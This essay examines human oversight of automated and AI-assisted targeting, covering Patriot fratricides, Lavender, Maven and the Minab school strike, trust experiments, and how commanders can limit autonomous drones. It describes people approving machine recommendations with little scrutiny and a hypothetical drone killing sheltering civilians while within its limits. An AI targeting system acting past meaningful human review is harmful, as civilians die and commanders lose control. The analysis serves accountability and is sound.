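The best-documented cases come from Patriot, a US Army air defence system that entered service in the 1980s. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years' experience with such systems, much of it as an engineering psychologist for the Army. Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly jets, but Patriot covers lower airspace where many friendly jets fly.

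Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery's crew. The crew sent the coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and killed the pilot and the navigator.

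Americans for Responsible Innovation says the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, says about one minute. The inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, so its figure is more reliable. Although a minute is short, it is several times as long as motorists need to take in the traffic around them.

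The crew mostly lacked information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see what was happening in the wider airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted signal had also failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world. A narrower definition based on the missiles Iraq was known to have might have excluded the Tornado.

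Trust also played a part, as the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had held their fire. The crew had some time to wait, but their training discouraged it. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of how much control people have over air defence systems, reports that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire.

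The Army had prepared its batteries for heavy missile attacks that never came. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon review which found that, in the first 30 days of fighting, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks that they might have had to counter, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With so many more aircraft than missiles, even a very accurate computer would give a high proportion of false warnings. If it recognised all nine attacks and mistook only one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would raise about nine false alarms, and about half of its warnings would be wrong. An operator who had heard that the system was more than 99.9 per cent accurate on aircraft would not know that a given warning was as likely as not to be a friendly jet.

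### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system identified as a ballistic missile. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only meant to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so readying the launchers let the system fire, and the first available launcher engaged. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

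In Hawley's account, nobody approved the shot. But according to a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted by Brookings, the system recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". That would make this a plain case of too much trust, whereas in Hawley's version the director didn't know which mode the machine was in, or forgot under pressure. Hawley was closely involved in the Army's follow-up research and explains the sequence in more detail, which counts in his favour. There was also less time than for the Tornado. CBS News reported that an operator who sees the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile has just seconds to override the system.

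An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. The crews in both accidents had done what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley had warned about the problem in a paper written in 1992, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Army came to rely on the automatic mode, cut crews' training and put less experienced people in the control stations. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

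The Army afterwards added oversight of decisions to engage, and it now teaches trainees how to question the computer's classifications. Brookings reports that the Army's manual requires crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles manually, but that crews typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. That rule alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when an exercise departed from its script.

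### Other air defence crews

Bode and Watts catalogued the automated functions of 28 air defence systems and studied how people interacted with such systems in several fatal accidents. One of these accidents is closer than the Tornado case to the ten-second decision described in popular accounts. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor-M1 missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. According to the Iranian commander, they had also been warned of incoming cruise missiles, and they tried to ask their superiors for permission but could not get through.

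More time would have helped this crew, but so would a display of civilian flights, which a stand-alone system like the Tor does not normally have. It is unclear whether the system was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts suspect manual, because the software was unlikely to confuse an airliner with a cruise missile, which flies very differently. If they are right, the frightened crew made the mistake largely by themselves.

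People can also err by trusting the machine too little. When the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its computers were displaying the airliner's flight path correctly, but the crew disregarded them. Officers have to know when to trust the system, and a general instruction to be sceptical doesn't teach them that.

Bode and Watts argue that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They say meaningful control over a particular attack requires an operator to understand how the system reaches its decisions, including its known weaknesses, to understand the situation, and to be able to scrutinise what the machine proposes. The accidents they examined support these three conditions reasonably well, but are weaker evidence for the broader claim that control of air defence has become meaningless. Bode and Watts looked at crews whose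 control had failed, and crews that recognise an airliner and hold their fire seldom become case studies.

### Lavender

Air defence crews judge one object at a time, but in Gaza the dispute is over how carefully Israeli officers checked a list of people. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They described a program called Lavender that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, at one stage as many as 37,000 people. According to Fortune’s (2024) summary of the reports, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched.

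In the early weeks, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's list without checking why it had marked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was a man. That officer, or another who worked the same way, told the Guardian about reviewing dozens of targets a day with "zero added-value as a human", in a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They worked this way even though Lavender had a known error rate of about 10 per cent.

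If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming that each target was a man would remove any women from the list, but it would not catch a man wrongly listed because of his contacts or because he had a relative's phone.

A shortage of time explains only part of this. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would have taken about 26 people a month, which an army with a large intelligence service could have managed. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, the Guardian's sources recalled that before October 2023 several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign off on it, but that afterwards superiors shouted at them to produce more targets. One officer also thought the machine more trustworthy than colleagues who were grieving for people killed on 7 October, because it "did it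 coldly".

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the hurried reviews to what was probably a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tiredness. "Automation bias" is an awkward label for part of this behaviour because it suggests a reviewer who forgets that the machine can be wrong. These officers say they knew roughly how often it was wrong and that the army had approved its use anyway. If so, their superiors had accepted the errors as policy, and a more suspicious reviewer would have been working against the system's design.

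The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives who could be attacked. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each.

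Some of this is compatible with what the officers said. A database can rank people, and directives can require a careful examination that tired officers don't carry out. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But the officers and the military directly contradict each other on whether the army required an independent check in the first weeks of the war. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts, while the military has an obvious interest in the answer. Still, six people with first-hand experience broadly agree, which is substantial evidence that the reviews they describe took place. Their accounts cannot establish how common such reviews were across the whole army. The military could show this by releasing the times at which officers opened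 and approved each file.

### Maven in Syria and Somalia

American forces were using AI to find targets several years before Lavender became known. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, began running software on drone video from Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian casualty monitor Airwars, takes this date and much else from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

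The book describes a case from the October 2019 raid in Syria that killed the leader of Islamic State. Most surveillance was trained on the leader's compound, and Maven's software picked out a vehicle nearby that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The survivor later told the American broadcaster NPR that the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim and has never released the results of a second review it opened after NPR's reporting.

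The software correctly detected a vehicle. If the labourer's account is accurate, the commander had to infer from the vehicle's position that it was a threat, and the detection could not show who was inside. Better detection can make this problem worse by bringing more objects to a commander's attention without adding much to what the commander knows about each.

Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased with the introduction of AI, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. This falls well short of showing that Maven caused additional deaths. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is still classified, so outsiders cannot compare them with strikes that did not. President Trump had also loosened the rules for attacks in Somalia earlier in 2017, and American forces then struck more often, which could have increased the harm even without AI. The analysis is more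 useful as evidence against the hope that better detection alone would spare civilians. If Maven had that effect in Somalia, it was too small to distinguish from the effects of the other changes.

### The Iran war and the school at Minab

By the time the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven had grown from a video tool into a system central to American targeting. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, describes how Maven combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, with Anthropic's language model Claude as an additional layer of reasoning. American forces reportedly struck a thousand or more targets on the first day and more than 13,000 over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours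 or days to seconds.

Armed forces usually prepare the opening targets of a war well in advance, particularly fixed ones such as naval bases, so a thousand strikes in a day need not require a thousand decisions that day. An analyst may have spent a week in 2025 on a target that a missile hit in the first hour of the war. Only the final check that nothing had changed would then be hurried.

On that first day, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who say at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval installation. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the school building was inside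 the military compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

The wall had thus been visible for about ten years to anyone who compared the target file with a recent image. Press reports based on US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Outdated intelligence means that the reviewers had the wrong information. Ignored warnings mean that the right information existed but either did not reach them or did not persuade them. Over-reliance on AI suggests that they accepted a recommendation they could have questioned. All three may have contributed, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is impossible to say how much each did.

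The software's role is no clearer. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its product was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That could be true even if Maven proposed the school as a target, because software that accurately displays a ten-year-old entry is working as designed. One might still fault a design that let a reviewer approve the entry without seeing how old it was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

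Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They apparently spoke at the hearing announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a notice from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which is part of the House of Representatives. Seven weeks later, in *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about how they use AI in targeting and protect civilians from it.

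### Experiments on trust

Real strikes rarely show whether a person would have decided differently without the machine. Experimenters can test this by asking people for a judgement, showing them the machine's advice and then letting them change their minds.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 participants in all. Pictures flashed past for less than a second each, with symbols marking them as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian, heard a robot's opinion and made a final decision on whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement about two times in three, and their accuracy fell from about 70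 per cent to little better than chance. Making the robot more human in appearance and behaviour increased their trust only modestly.

Participants had only a blurred memory to go on, and nobody had told them that the robot was guessing. The result shows that people will give a machine's advice a good deal of weight in a decision to kill before they have any evidence that it is reliable. This isn't necessarily irrational, because deferring to a second opinion is sensible for someone who is unsure and assumes that the adviser is competent. A Patriot crew or a targeting cell would have some experience of its system, which could correct this tendency or, after a long run of successes, strengthen it.

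A much larger experiment used a task closer to air defence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Willingness to follow advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and whether the experimenters had described the adviser as highly competent.

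If soldiers follow the same curve, a short course on new targeting software could make them more deferential than no course would. This would fit Hawley's complaint that the Army taught Patriot crews rote drills and confidence in the system. But the participants in both experiments were members of the public or students, who faced no enemy, no superior demanding more targets and no risk of killing civilians. Officers have more expertise, which should help them resist bad advice, but they are also under more pressure to accept it. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

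### The case for the reviewers

Some officers think critics underrate what people still do. In *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), US Army lieutenant colonel Matthew Fecteau calls it a misunderstanding to think that people now approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. He says software sorts and ranks the intelligence, analysts verify it, lawyers review the proposed strike and a commander decides. He thinks flawed intelligence and the fog of war are more likely than AI to have caused the Minab strike, and says people had validated the target with satellite images.

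Fecteau is right that a quick approval may come at the end of a long process. If three analysts have spent a day on a target, the commander who signs in half a minute is relying on their work, as commanders always have. The Air Force's planning experiments also support him, since people caught errors in the software's plans. But he mainly describes what doctrine requires, and the Lavender dispute is about whether practice followed the rules. If the reviewers he defends at Minab examined satellite images of a school and approved it as a military target, they took part in the decision, but their check failed. Fecteau himself worries that reviewers will increasingly confirm the model's logic when they should challenge it.

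Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that a reviewer may be unable to challenge a machine-selected target. The system selects the features it has learned to treat as relevant, combines them and presents the result as a target ready for approval, without most of the context a person would need to judge whether, say, a man carrying a radio is a fighter. Villar accepts tools that only display intelligence and leave people to work out who or what is a target. The distinction is less firm than she suggests, because a finished target file can include the original images and recordings. Whether reviewers open them depends on their time and orders.

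Both sides would have better evidence if armed forces published how many proposed targets their reviewers reject. For example, a list of 1,000 proposed targets might include 100 mistakes.

| | Catches half of the mistakes, and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good targets | Catches 5 of the 100 mistakes, and rejects nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Targets approved | 905 | 995 |
| Mistakes among them | 50 | 95 |
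| Share of approved targets that are mistakes | 5.5 per cent | 9.5 per cent |

The careful reviewer in the left-hand column prevents 45 more wrongful strikes than the careless one and gives up 45 legitimate targets to do so. The careful reviewer still approves nine targets in ten, so a high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, though a rate of 99.5 per cent on a list with a known 10 per cent error rate would come close. Neither the American nor the Israeli military is known to have published such figures for Maven or Lavender.

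## What can a commander control without approving each strike?

A commander who cannot examine each target can still limit what kinds of target the machines may attack, where, for how long and how often, and can change these limits during the mission. Because software will not question a senseless order as a gun crew might, the written limits have to prevent mistakes that the crew might have caught.

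### Before the mission

The bluntest control is not to use the weapon at all. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, one of the weapons the Pentagon developed in the 1980s and 1990s, was a small flying bomb that searched an area for vehicles and chose which to hit. It worked in tests, but Deveraux recounts that Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong vehicle, especially if it searched a larger area or flew for longer. The Navy did field a version of the Tomahawk missile that searched for ships beyond the horizon, but never fired it at an enemy. Scharre, whom Deveraux quotes, thinks commanders hesitate to fire such an expensive weapon unless they know the target is there.

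Cheap drones remove that hesitation, so a rule has to replace it. Deveraux suggests that commanders state in their orders why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon, for example because the enemy is jamming radios or the unit has no air support.

Next, the commander decides what the weapon may attack. An order can list permitted targets, such as air-defence systems, or forbidden ones, such as people and wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. Deveraux prefers prohibitions because they leave commanders more room to judge the situation. That is reasonable for a Pentagon-wide policy, but for the settings of a particular weapon, a list of permitted targets is safer because it rules out anything nobody thought of, such as a mobile crane. Its entries also have to be narrow, because "tracked vehicles" would include excavators.

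Limits on area work best where nearly everything in the area is military. In 2018 the American delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons gave the example of a system confined to an enemy headquarters complex, and compared it to artillery fire on the same ground. Confining a weapon to an area of the same size on farmland mainly limits how many harmless objects it comes across. Limits on search time and on the number of weapons do the same. Two drones that each search for twelve hours will come across very roughly four times as many tractors as one drone that searches for six.

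A commander can also cap the number of attacks. The most reliable cap is physical, because a force that launches six single-use drones can make at most six attacks, whatever the software does. If the commander launches twenty and allows only six attacks, the drones have to keep a shared count, and a drone that has lost contact with the others cannot detect when they have reached the limit.

### How much error to accept

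In an essay for the Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro gives the example of an intelligence report that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers then see a white van, which may be carrying explosives or furniture. A stricter test for attacking vans would kill fewer bystanders but let more bombers through. Santoro argues that leaders should decide in advance which balance of these errors is acceptable, because individual operators under time pressure cannot do so consistently.

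Suppose that 500 white vans pass in a week and five of them carry explosives. A loose test that catches four of the five and wrongly selects 2 per cent of the others would lead to attacks on about ten harmless vans. A strict test that catches two of the five and wrongly selects 0.2 per cent of the others would lead to an attack on about one. As with Patriot's warnings, even a highly accurate test can 
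select many harmless targets when nearly everything that passes is harmless. A commander should therefore ask how many wrong attacks to expect in the place where the system will be used. The answer depends on how many harmless vans drive through it, which the engineers cannot know when they design the system.

Air defence officers already make this kind of choice. American doctrine lets a commander facing many missiles at once accept less certain identification so that fewer get through, even though this raises the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft.

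### Which decisions must come back to a person

A commander who delegates most strikes can still require human approval for some of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) offers five criteria for a similar choice in software security, where AI now writes, defends and attacks programs: the consequences of an action, whether anyone can reverse it, how urgent it is, whether anyone can verify the machine's answer, and how exposed the machine is to an adversary's manipulation.

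These criteria transfer fairly well to targeting. The decision to attack an enemy radar 500 metres inside a neutral country should go back to a person, because the attack could widen the war and an officer has time to check the map. Jamming the radar may need less scrutiny than destroying it, because the operator can switch the jammer off. The criteria conflict when an error would be grave and there is no time to ask a person, as with the missile that appears over a destroyer's horizon. Somebody has to decide in advance which criterion prevails in such cases.

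### Hold, tight and free

In air defence, commanders can change the limits during a fight by setting a weapons control status. Under "weapons hold", units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper authority orders it. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Changing from "tight" to "free" therefore allows units to fire at aircraft they cannot identify.

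In American practice, the area air defence commander sets the weapons control status for the whole joint force and can delegate that power to subordinates. The status can vary by area and by target, so batteries may be free against ballistic missiles but tight against aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory on how existing doctrine applies to air bases, lists this status as one of three tools for running an air defence battle. The area commander sets the conditions under which others may use these tools, based on the threat and how complex the engagements are. In the advisory's main example, an air base commander may use the base's own short-range weapons inside a defined zone around the base.

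The status lets a commander restrain hundreds of weapons with one word, without discussing individual targets. But the order has to reach them, and American forces generally pass it on by voice or text chat rather than over the data links between their computers. A crew then applies it. A drone swarm would need the order in a form that machines can read, and the commander would need to know which drones had received it.

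If a battery loses all communications, its commander continues under the last status received and the existing rules. Drones could do the same, or they could treat lost communications as an order to hold. Holding would mean giving up attacks whenever the enemy jams the link, but a drone that continues under old orders has no commander on the scene who might notice that the situation has changed.

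A weapons control status cannot correct a mistaken identification. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 believed a missile was coming straight at them. Every status permits self-defence, so "weapons hold" would probably not have saved the aircraft.

### Automatic and manual modes on a ship

An Aegis ship's radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). No officer can attend to that many, so the captain chooses how the system will treat each kind of target. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation for a ship's main missions, which include defence against aircraft and attacks on submarines. Broadly, the crew takes each step in manual operation, and the semi-automatic and automatic modes work like Patriot's.

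The crew can refine these modes with doctrines loaded in advance. According to the specification, these doctrines adjust and select the system's automatic reactions to particular threats and surroundings. The captain in the strait could use them to set automatic fire towards the coast and manual fire elsewhere. Individual weapons can have modes too. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text, describes automatic and manual anti-air modes for the rapid-firing gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. A captain might leave this gun on automatic but have a person release the longer-range missiles, because a threat within the gun's range leaves almost no time for a decision.

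The captain also decides who may change the modes. *Battle Orders*, Navy guidance on the standing orders that captains write for their ships, lists the selection of equipment modes among the minimum contents. It also prompts the captain to decide how much latitude to give the tactical action officer, who fights the ship on the captain's behalf, to authorise weapons release. The guidance covers ships in general, and individual Aegis captains may divide the authority differently. Older gunnery doctrine, issued by the U.S. Pacific Fleet when torpedo planes were a main threat, made the captain responsible for opening fire but called for delegating that authority when time was all-important.

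Changing a setting can cause an accident, as happened in Hawley's account of the F-18 shootdown when the order came to ready Patriot's launchers. The officer needs to see what the weapon will do if a target appears, both now and after the next change, because a console that only names the current mode would not prevent such an accident.

A commander can also withdraw authority altogether. When one air defence headquarters temporarily hands another the power to authorise engagements, American doctrine has both headquarters and their units acknowledge the transfer. Otherwise each headquarters might assume the other was in charge. Withdrawing authority prevents new attacks but does not recall a weapon already in flight.

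### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux's framework is mainly about the people who plan a mission. The first of its four pillars, "certification", would put one organisation in charge of doctrine and training for autonomous weapons. Operators would earn a formal qualification through classes and evaluated simulated missions, much as soldiers now qualify to observe and direct artillery and air strikes. Patriot's history supports this pillar, because crews with rote training deferred to a machine they didn't understand.

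The "authority" pillar covers who may release a weapon and what they must do first. Deveraux proposes that when a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, the planning should count as the human judgement that American policy requires. This would give commanders a clear rule, but good planning is evidence of good judgement only at the time of launch. A careful plan can be wrong hours later, so if a weapon flies for twelve hours, somebody has to keep exercising judgement after launch.

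For "restrictions", Deveraux suggests a checklist that staffs would use to set flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact, then to adjust the permitted targets for each phase of the operation. Staffs would be less likely to forget an important limit, but they would still have to decide how large the engagement area should be and how much error to accept.

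"Accountability" means investigating mistakes with technical experts and recording them in a database, as the Pentagon does for aviation safety. The comparison is a little optimistic, because an air force will notice when one of its aircraft crashes, but a mistaken strike on a bus behind enemy lines may go unreported. Deveraux accepts that many strikes deep in enemy territory would go unobserved. The database would therefore be least complete for the missions with the least human supervision.

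### Control through design and monitoring

Santoro would have people make the most important decisions even earlier, when they design and configure the system. Leaders would decide what errors are acceptable and set the legal and doctrinal constraints. During operations, people would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in its pattern of attacks, instead of trying to overrule individual strikes. Santoro argues that an operator under fire is tired and frightened, has no more information than the system, and has less capacity to process it.

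This fits the evidence on hurried reviewers. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target adds little and might do more good by asking why the number of targets has doubled since yesterday. Responsibility would extend along the whole chain. Santoro would treat an engineer who followed sound procedures and made an honest mistake differently from one who ignored a known fault, as military justice already does with soldiers.

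The argument depends on the operator having no more information than the machine. That is roughly true on a destroyer with seconds to act, but often false in a headquarters, where an officer may have just heard about a local truce or may know that Thursday is market day. Santoro replies that if such cues are systematic enough to guide people, engineers can in principle build them into a model. But the model would need examples to learn from and a way to receive the news, and a phone call from a village mayor provides neither. Monitoring for drift also can't prevent the first wrong attack, because a pattern only shows up after several.

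### Intent written into software

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026), researchers at the US National Defense University, propose a model called Synthesized Command and Control. It divides autonomy into five levels, from software that gathers data to systems that direct themselves. As the level rises, human authority moves from individual decisions into design and policy. Commanders would adjust the level to the mission's risk and urgency. The system would keep auditable logs and would have to stop for a human decision at defined "escalation thresholds".

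A month later, in May, the same two researchers took a different position in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), objecting to halting an automated process at a crucial point to ask for human input. They argued that by the time a person is asked about a strike, the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that narrow the person's choice, and that asking at every earlier step would lose the speed of automation. They would instead translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape every decision the software makes.

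They express this in the language of signal processing. A(f) describes the system's behaviour by frequency *f*, meaning how quickly each part of it changes. The commander's intent and standing policy change slowly, and reactions to local conditions change fast. A weighting function W(f) strengthens or weakens each part, and the governed behaviour S(f) results from applying W to A. For an ordinary filter this would be

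S(f) = W(f) × A(f).

The formula is little help with the hard part, which is choosing W. How fast something changes is a poor guide to how much it matters. Refugees arriving at a farm is a sudden local event, and a commander would want the force to react to it at once. Annett and Giordano allow W to vary with the context, but then somebody has to tell the software which weights to use in which contexts.

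Weights and constraints also respond differently when a target's value changes. Suppose the software gives a radar 10 points, subtracts 3 for each civilian death it predicts, and attacks if the total is positive. It will attack if it predicts three deaths, but not four. If a second radar parks beside the first and the value rises to 20, the same software will attack even if it predicts six. A constraint that forbids any attack predicted to kill more than two civilians would keep the limit at two. The decision to subtract 3 points would be among the gravest in the operation, yet it could look like a technical setting. A commander should want the most important limits written as constraints and to approve the weights in terms of the deaths they permit.

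The April article's checkpoints are compatible with the May article's objection to halting if the checkpoints are rare. A force might attack listed targets without asking for approval but stop to ask before crossing a border or attacking a new class of target. Such decisions have large consequences and can often wait a few minutes. Annett and Giordano do not explicitly propose this compromise, and neither article gives specific thresholds or describes a trial of the model.

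### Plain-language orders for drone swarms

The Pentagon is already paying for software that turns a commander's orders into instructions for a swarm. On 13 January 2026 it launched a competition worth up to $100 million, now part of a programme called Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), the general in charge wanted people to command drones in plain language that states "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", without clicking through menus. NextGenDefense reported that the software must understand voice or text and combine data from across the fleet. The fleet may include air, land and sea vehicles.

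The Pentagon announced on 19 November that the programme had advanced and would let one operator direct a mixed fleet. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) says the results of the competition will become public when it ends. The related Swarm Forge effort planned a summer event for swarms of at least four drones with software from several makers. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials wanted the swarms to complete whole missions autonomously, including finding, fixing and "finishing" targets.

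Commanders can set limits more easily in plain language, but those limits are also easier to misunderstand. A lieutenant told to "keep the road closed until noon, and stay away from the village" would understand the order and would not blow up an ambulance to keep the road closed. Software has to translate "closed" into a set of permitted actions and "away" into a distance in metres. Soldiers commonly repeat an order back to show they have understood it. A drone swarm could similarly display its interpretation on a map, with the area, times and permitted targets, for the operator to confirm before launch. In the results, how often the software misread an order matters at least as much as how many drones one person can direct.

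### Twelve hours against air-defence radars

Deveraux considers hunting air-defence radars the most straightforward offensive use of autonomous weapons. The radars have distinctive signals, but they are hard to find and may be deep in enemy territory, so drones have to search for a long time. Suppose the enemy hides mobile radars in a strip of farmland 30 kilometres long and 20 wide, which friendly aircraft will cross during the night. The commander has six single-use drones, each with a radio receiver and a camera. Two take off at 18:00, two at 22:00 and two at 02:00, and each pair searches for four hours.

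| Limit | The commander's order |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop enemy radars from tracking aircraft that cross the strip tonight |
| Permitted targets | Three listed types of military radar, while transmitting, if the receiver and camera agree |
| Area | The strip, except within two kilometres of its four villages |
| Duration | 18:00 to 06:00, with each pair's permission ending after four hours |
| Number of attacks | One per drone, six in all |
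| Acceptable error | At most one wrong attack in 50, as measured in tests over similar country |
| Decisions for a person | Any unlisted radar, and any listed radar near a village |
| Lost contact | No attacks after 30 minutes of silence; return to base |
| Changes | The watch officer may tighten any limit; only the commander may loosen one |

If all six drones attack and their errors are independent, an error rate of one in 50 gives about an 11 per cent chance of at least one wrong attack that night. If the commander repeats the mission every night for 30 days, the drones will make 180 attacks and three or four will probably be wrong, which the commander may not accept even if the risk for a single night was acceptable.

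At 23:10 a listed radar starts transmitting beside a clinic in one of the villages. The drone identifies it correctly, but the area limit forbids an attack, so the drone reports the radar and flies on. The watch officer can route the aircraft around it or ask for jamming. The limit has worked as the commander intended, though the radar's survival is a military disadvantage.

The limits do not account for what happens earlier that evening. At 20:30 shelling drives the people of another village to a farm three kilometres away, where they shelter in a barn. Half an hour later an enemy crew parks a radar behind the barn and switches it on. The radar is on the list, the receiver and camera readings match, and the farm is inside the permitted area. The drone attacks and kills people in the barn, even though it has stayed within every limit and the map of excluded areas was correct when the staff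 drew it at 18:00.

A call to the watch officer at 20:45 could have prevented the 21:00 attack, provided the drone was still in contact and the officer marked the farm as excluded. But if the enemy had jammed the link at 20:40, the order's rule on silence would still have allowed it.

### When the battlefield changes

The main objection to advance limits, as the barn illustrates, is that nobody can foresee everything that will happen in a war. The Pacific Fleet's gunnery doctrine stated that it could not readily cover every situation, but the officers who read it were at the guns and could see what it had left out.

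Santoro answers that novelty is just as much of a problem for people. If a situation is too strange for a model trained on extensive operational data, a single exhausted operator is unlikely to handle it better. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that human intuition will cope, but it doesn't address the barn, where the drone's sensors showed an ordinary scene and only outside information revealed the danger. An instruction to hold fire in unfamiliar situations wouldn't have helped either, because the scene didn't look unfamiliar.

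Shorter permissions help more. If the situation changes at a random moment during a single twelve-hour order, the drones will act on an outdated map for six hours on average. If an officer checks the map and renews the order every four hours, the average falls to two. The order in the example ends each pair's permission after four hours, but that achieves little unless somebody rechecks the map before the next pair takes off. The commander can also make permission depend on an assumption, such as that the villagers are still in their villages, and suspend attacks at the first report that they have moved. Both measures need staff, and the second needs a working link to any drone already in the air.

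The enemy will also study the limits. If radar crews notice that the drones never attack near villages, they will park there, and if the drones always leave at 06:00, the crews will turn on their radars at 06:05. A commander can vary the hours, but loosening the rule on villages would endanger the villagers because of what the radar crews did.

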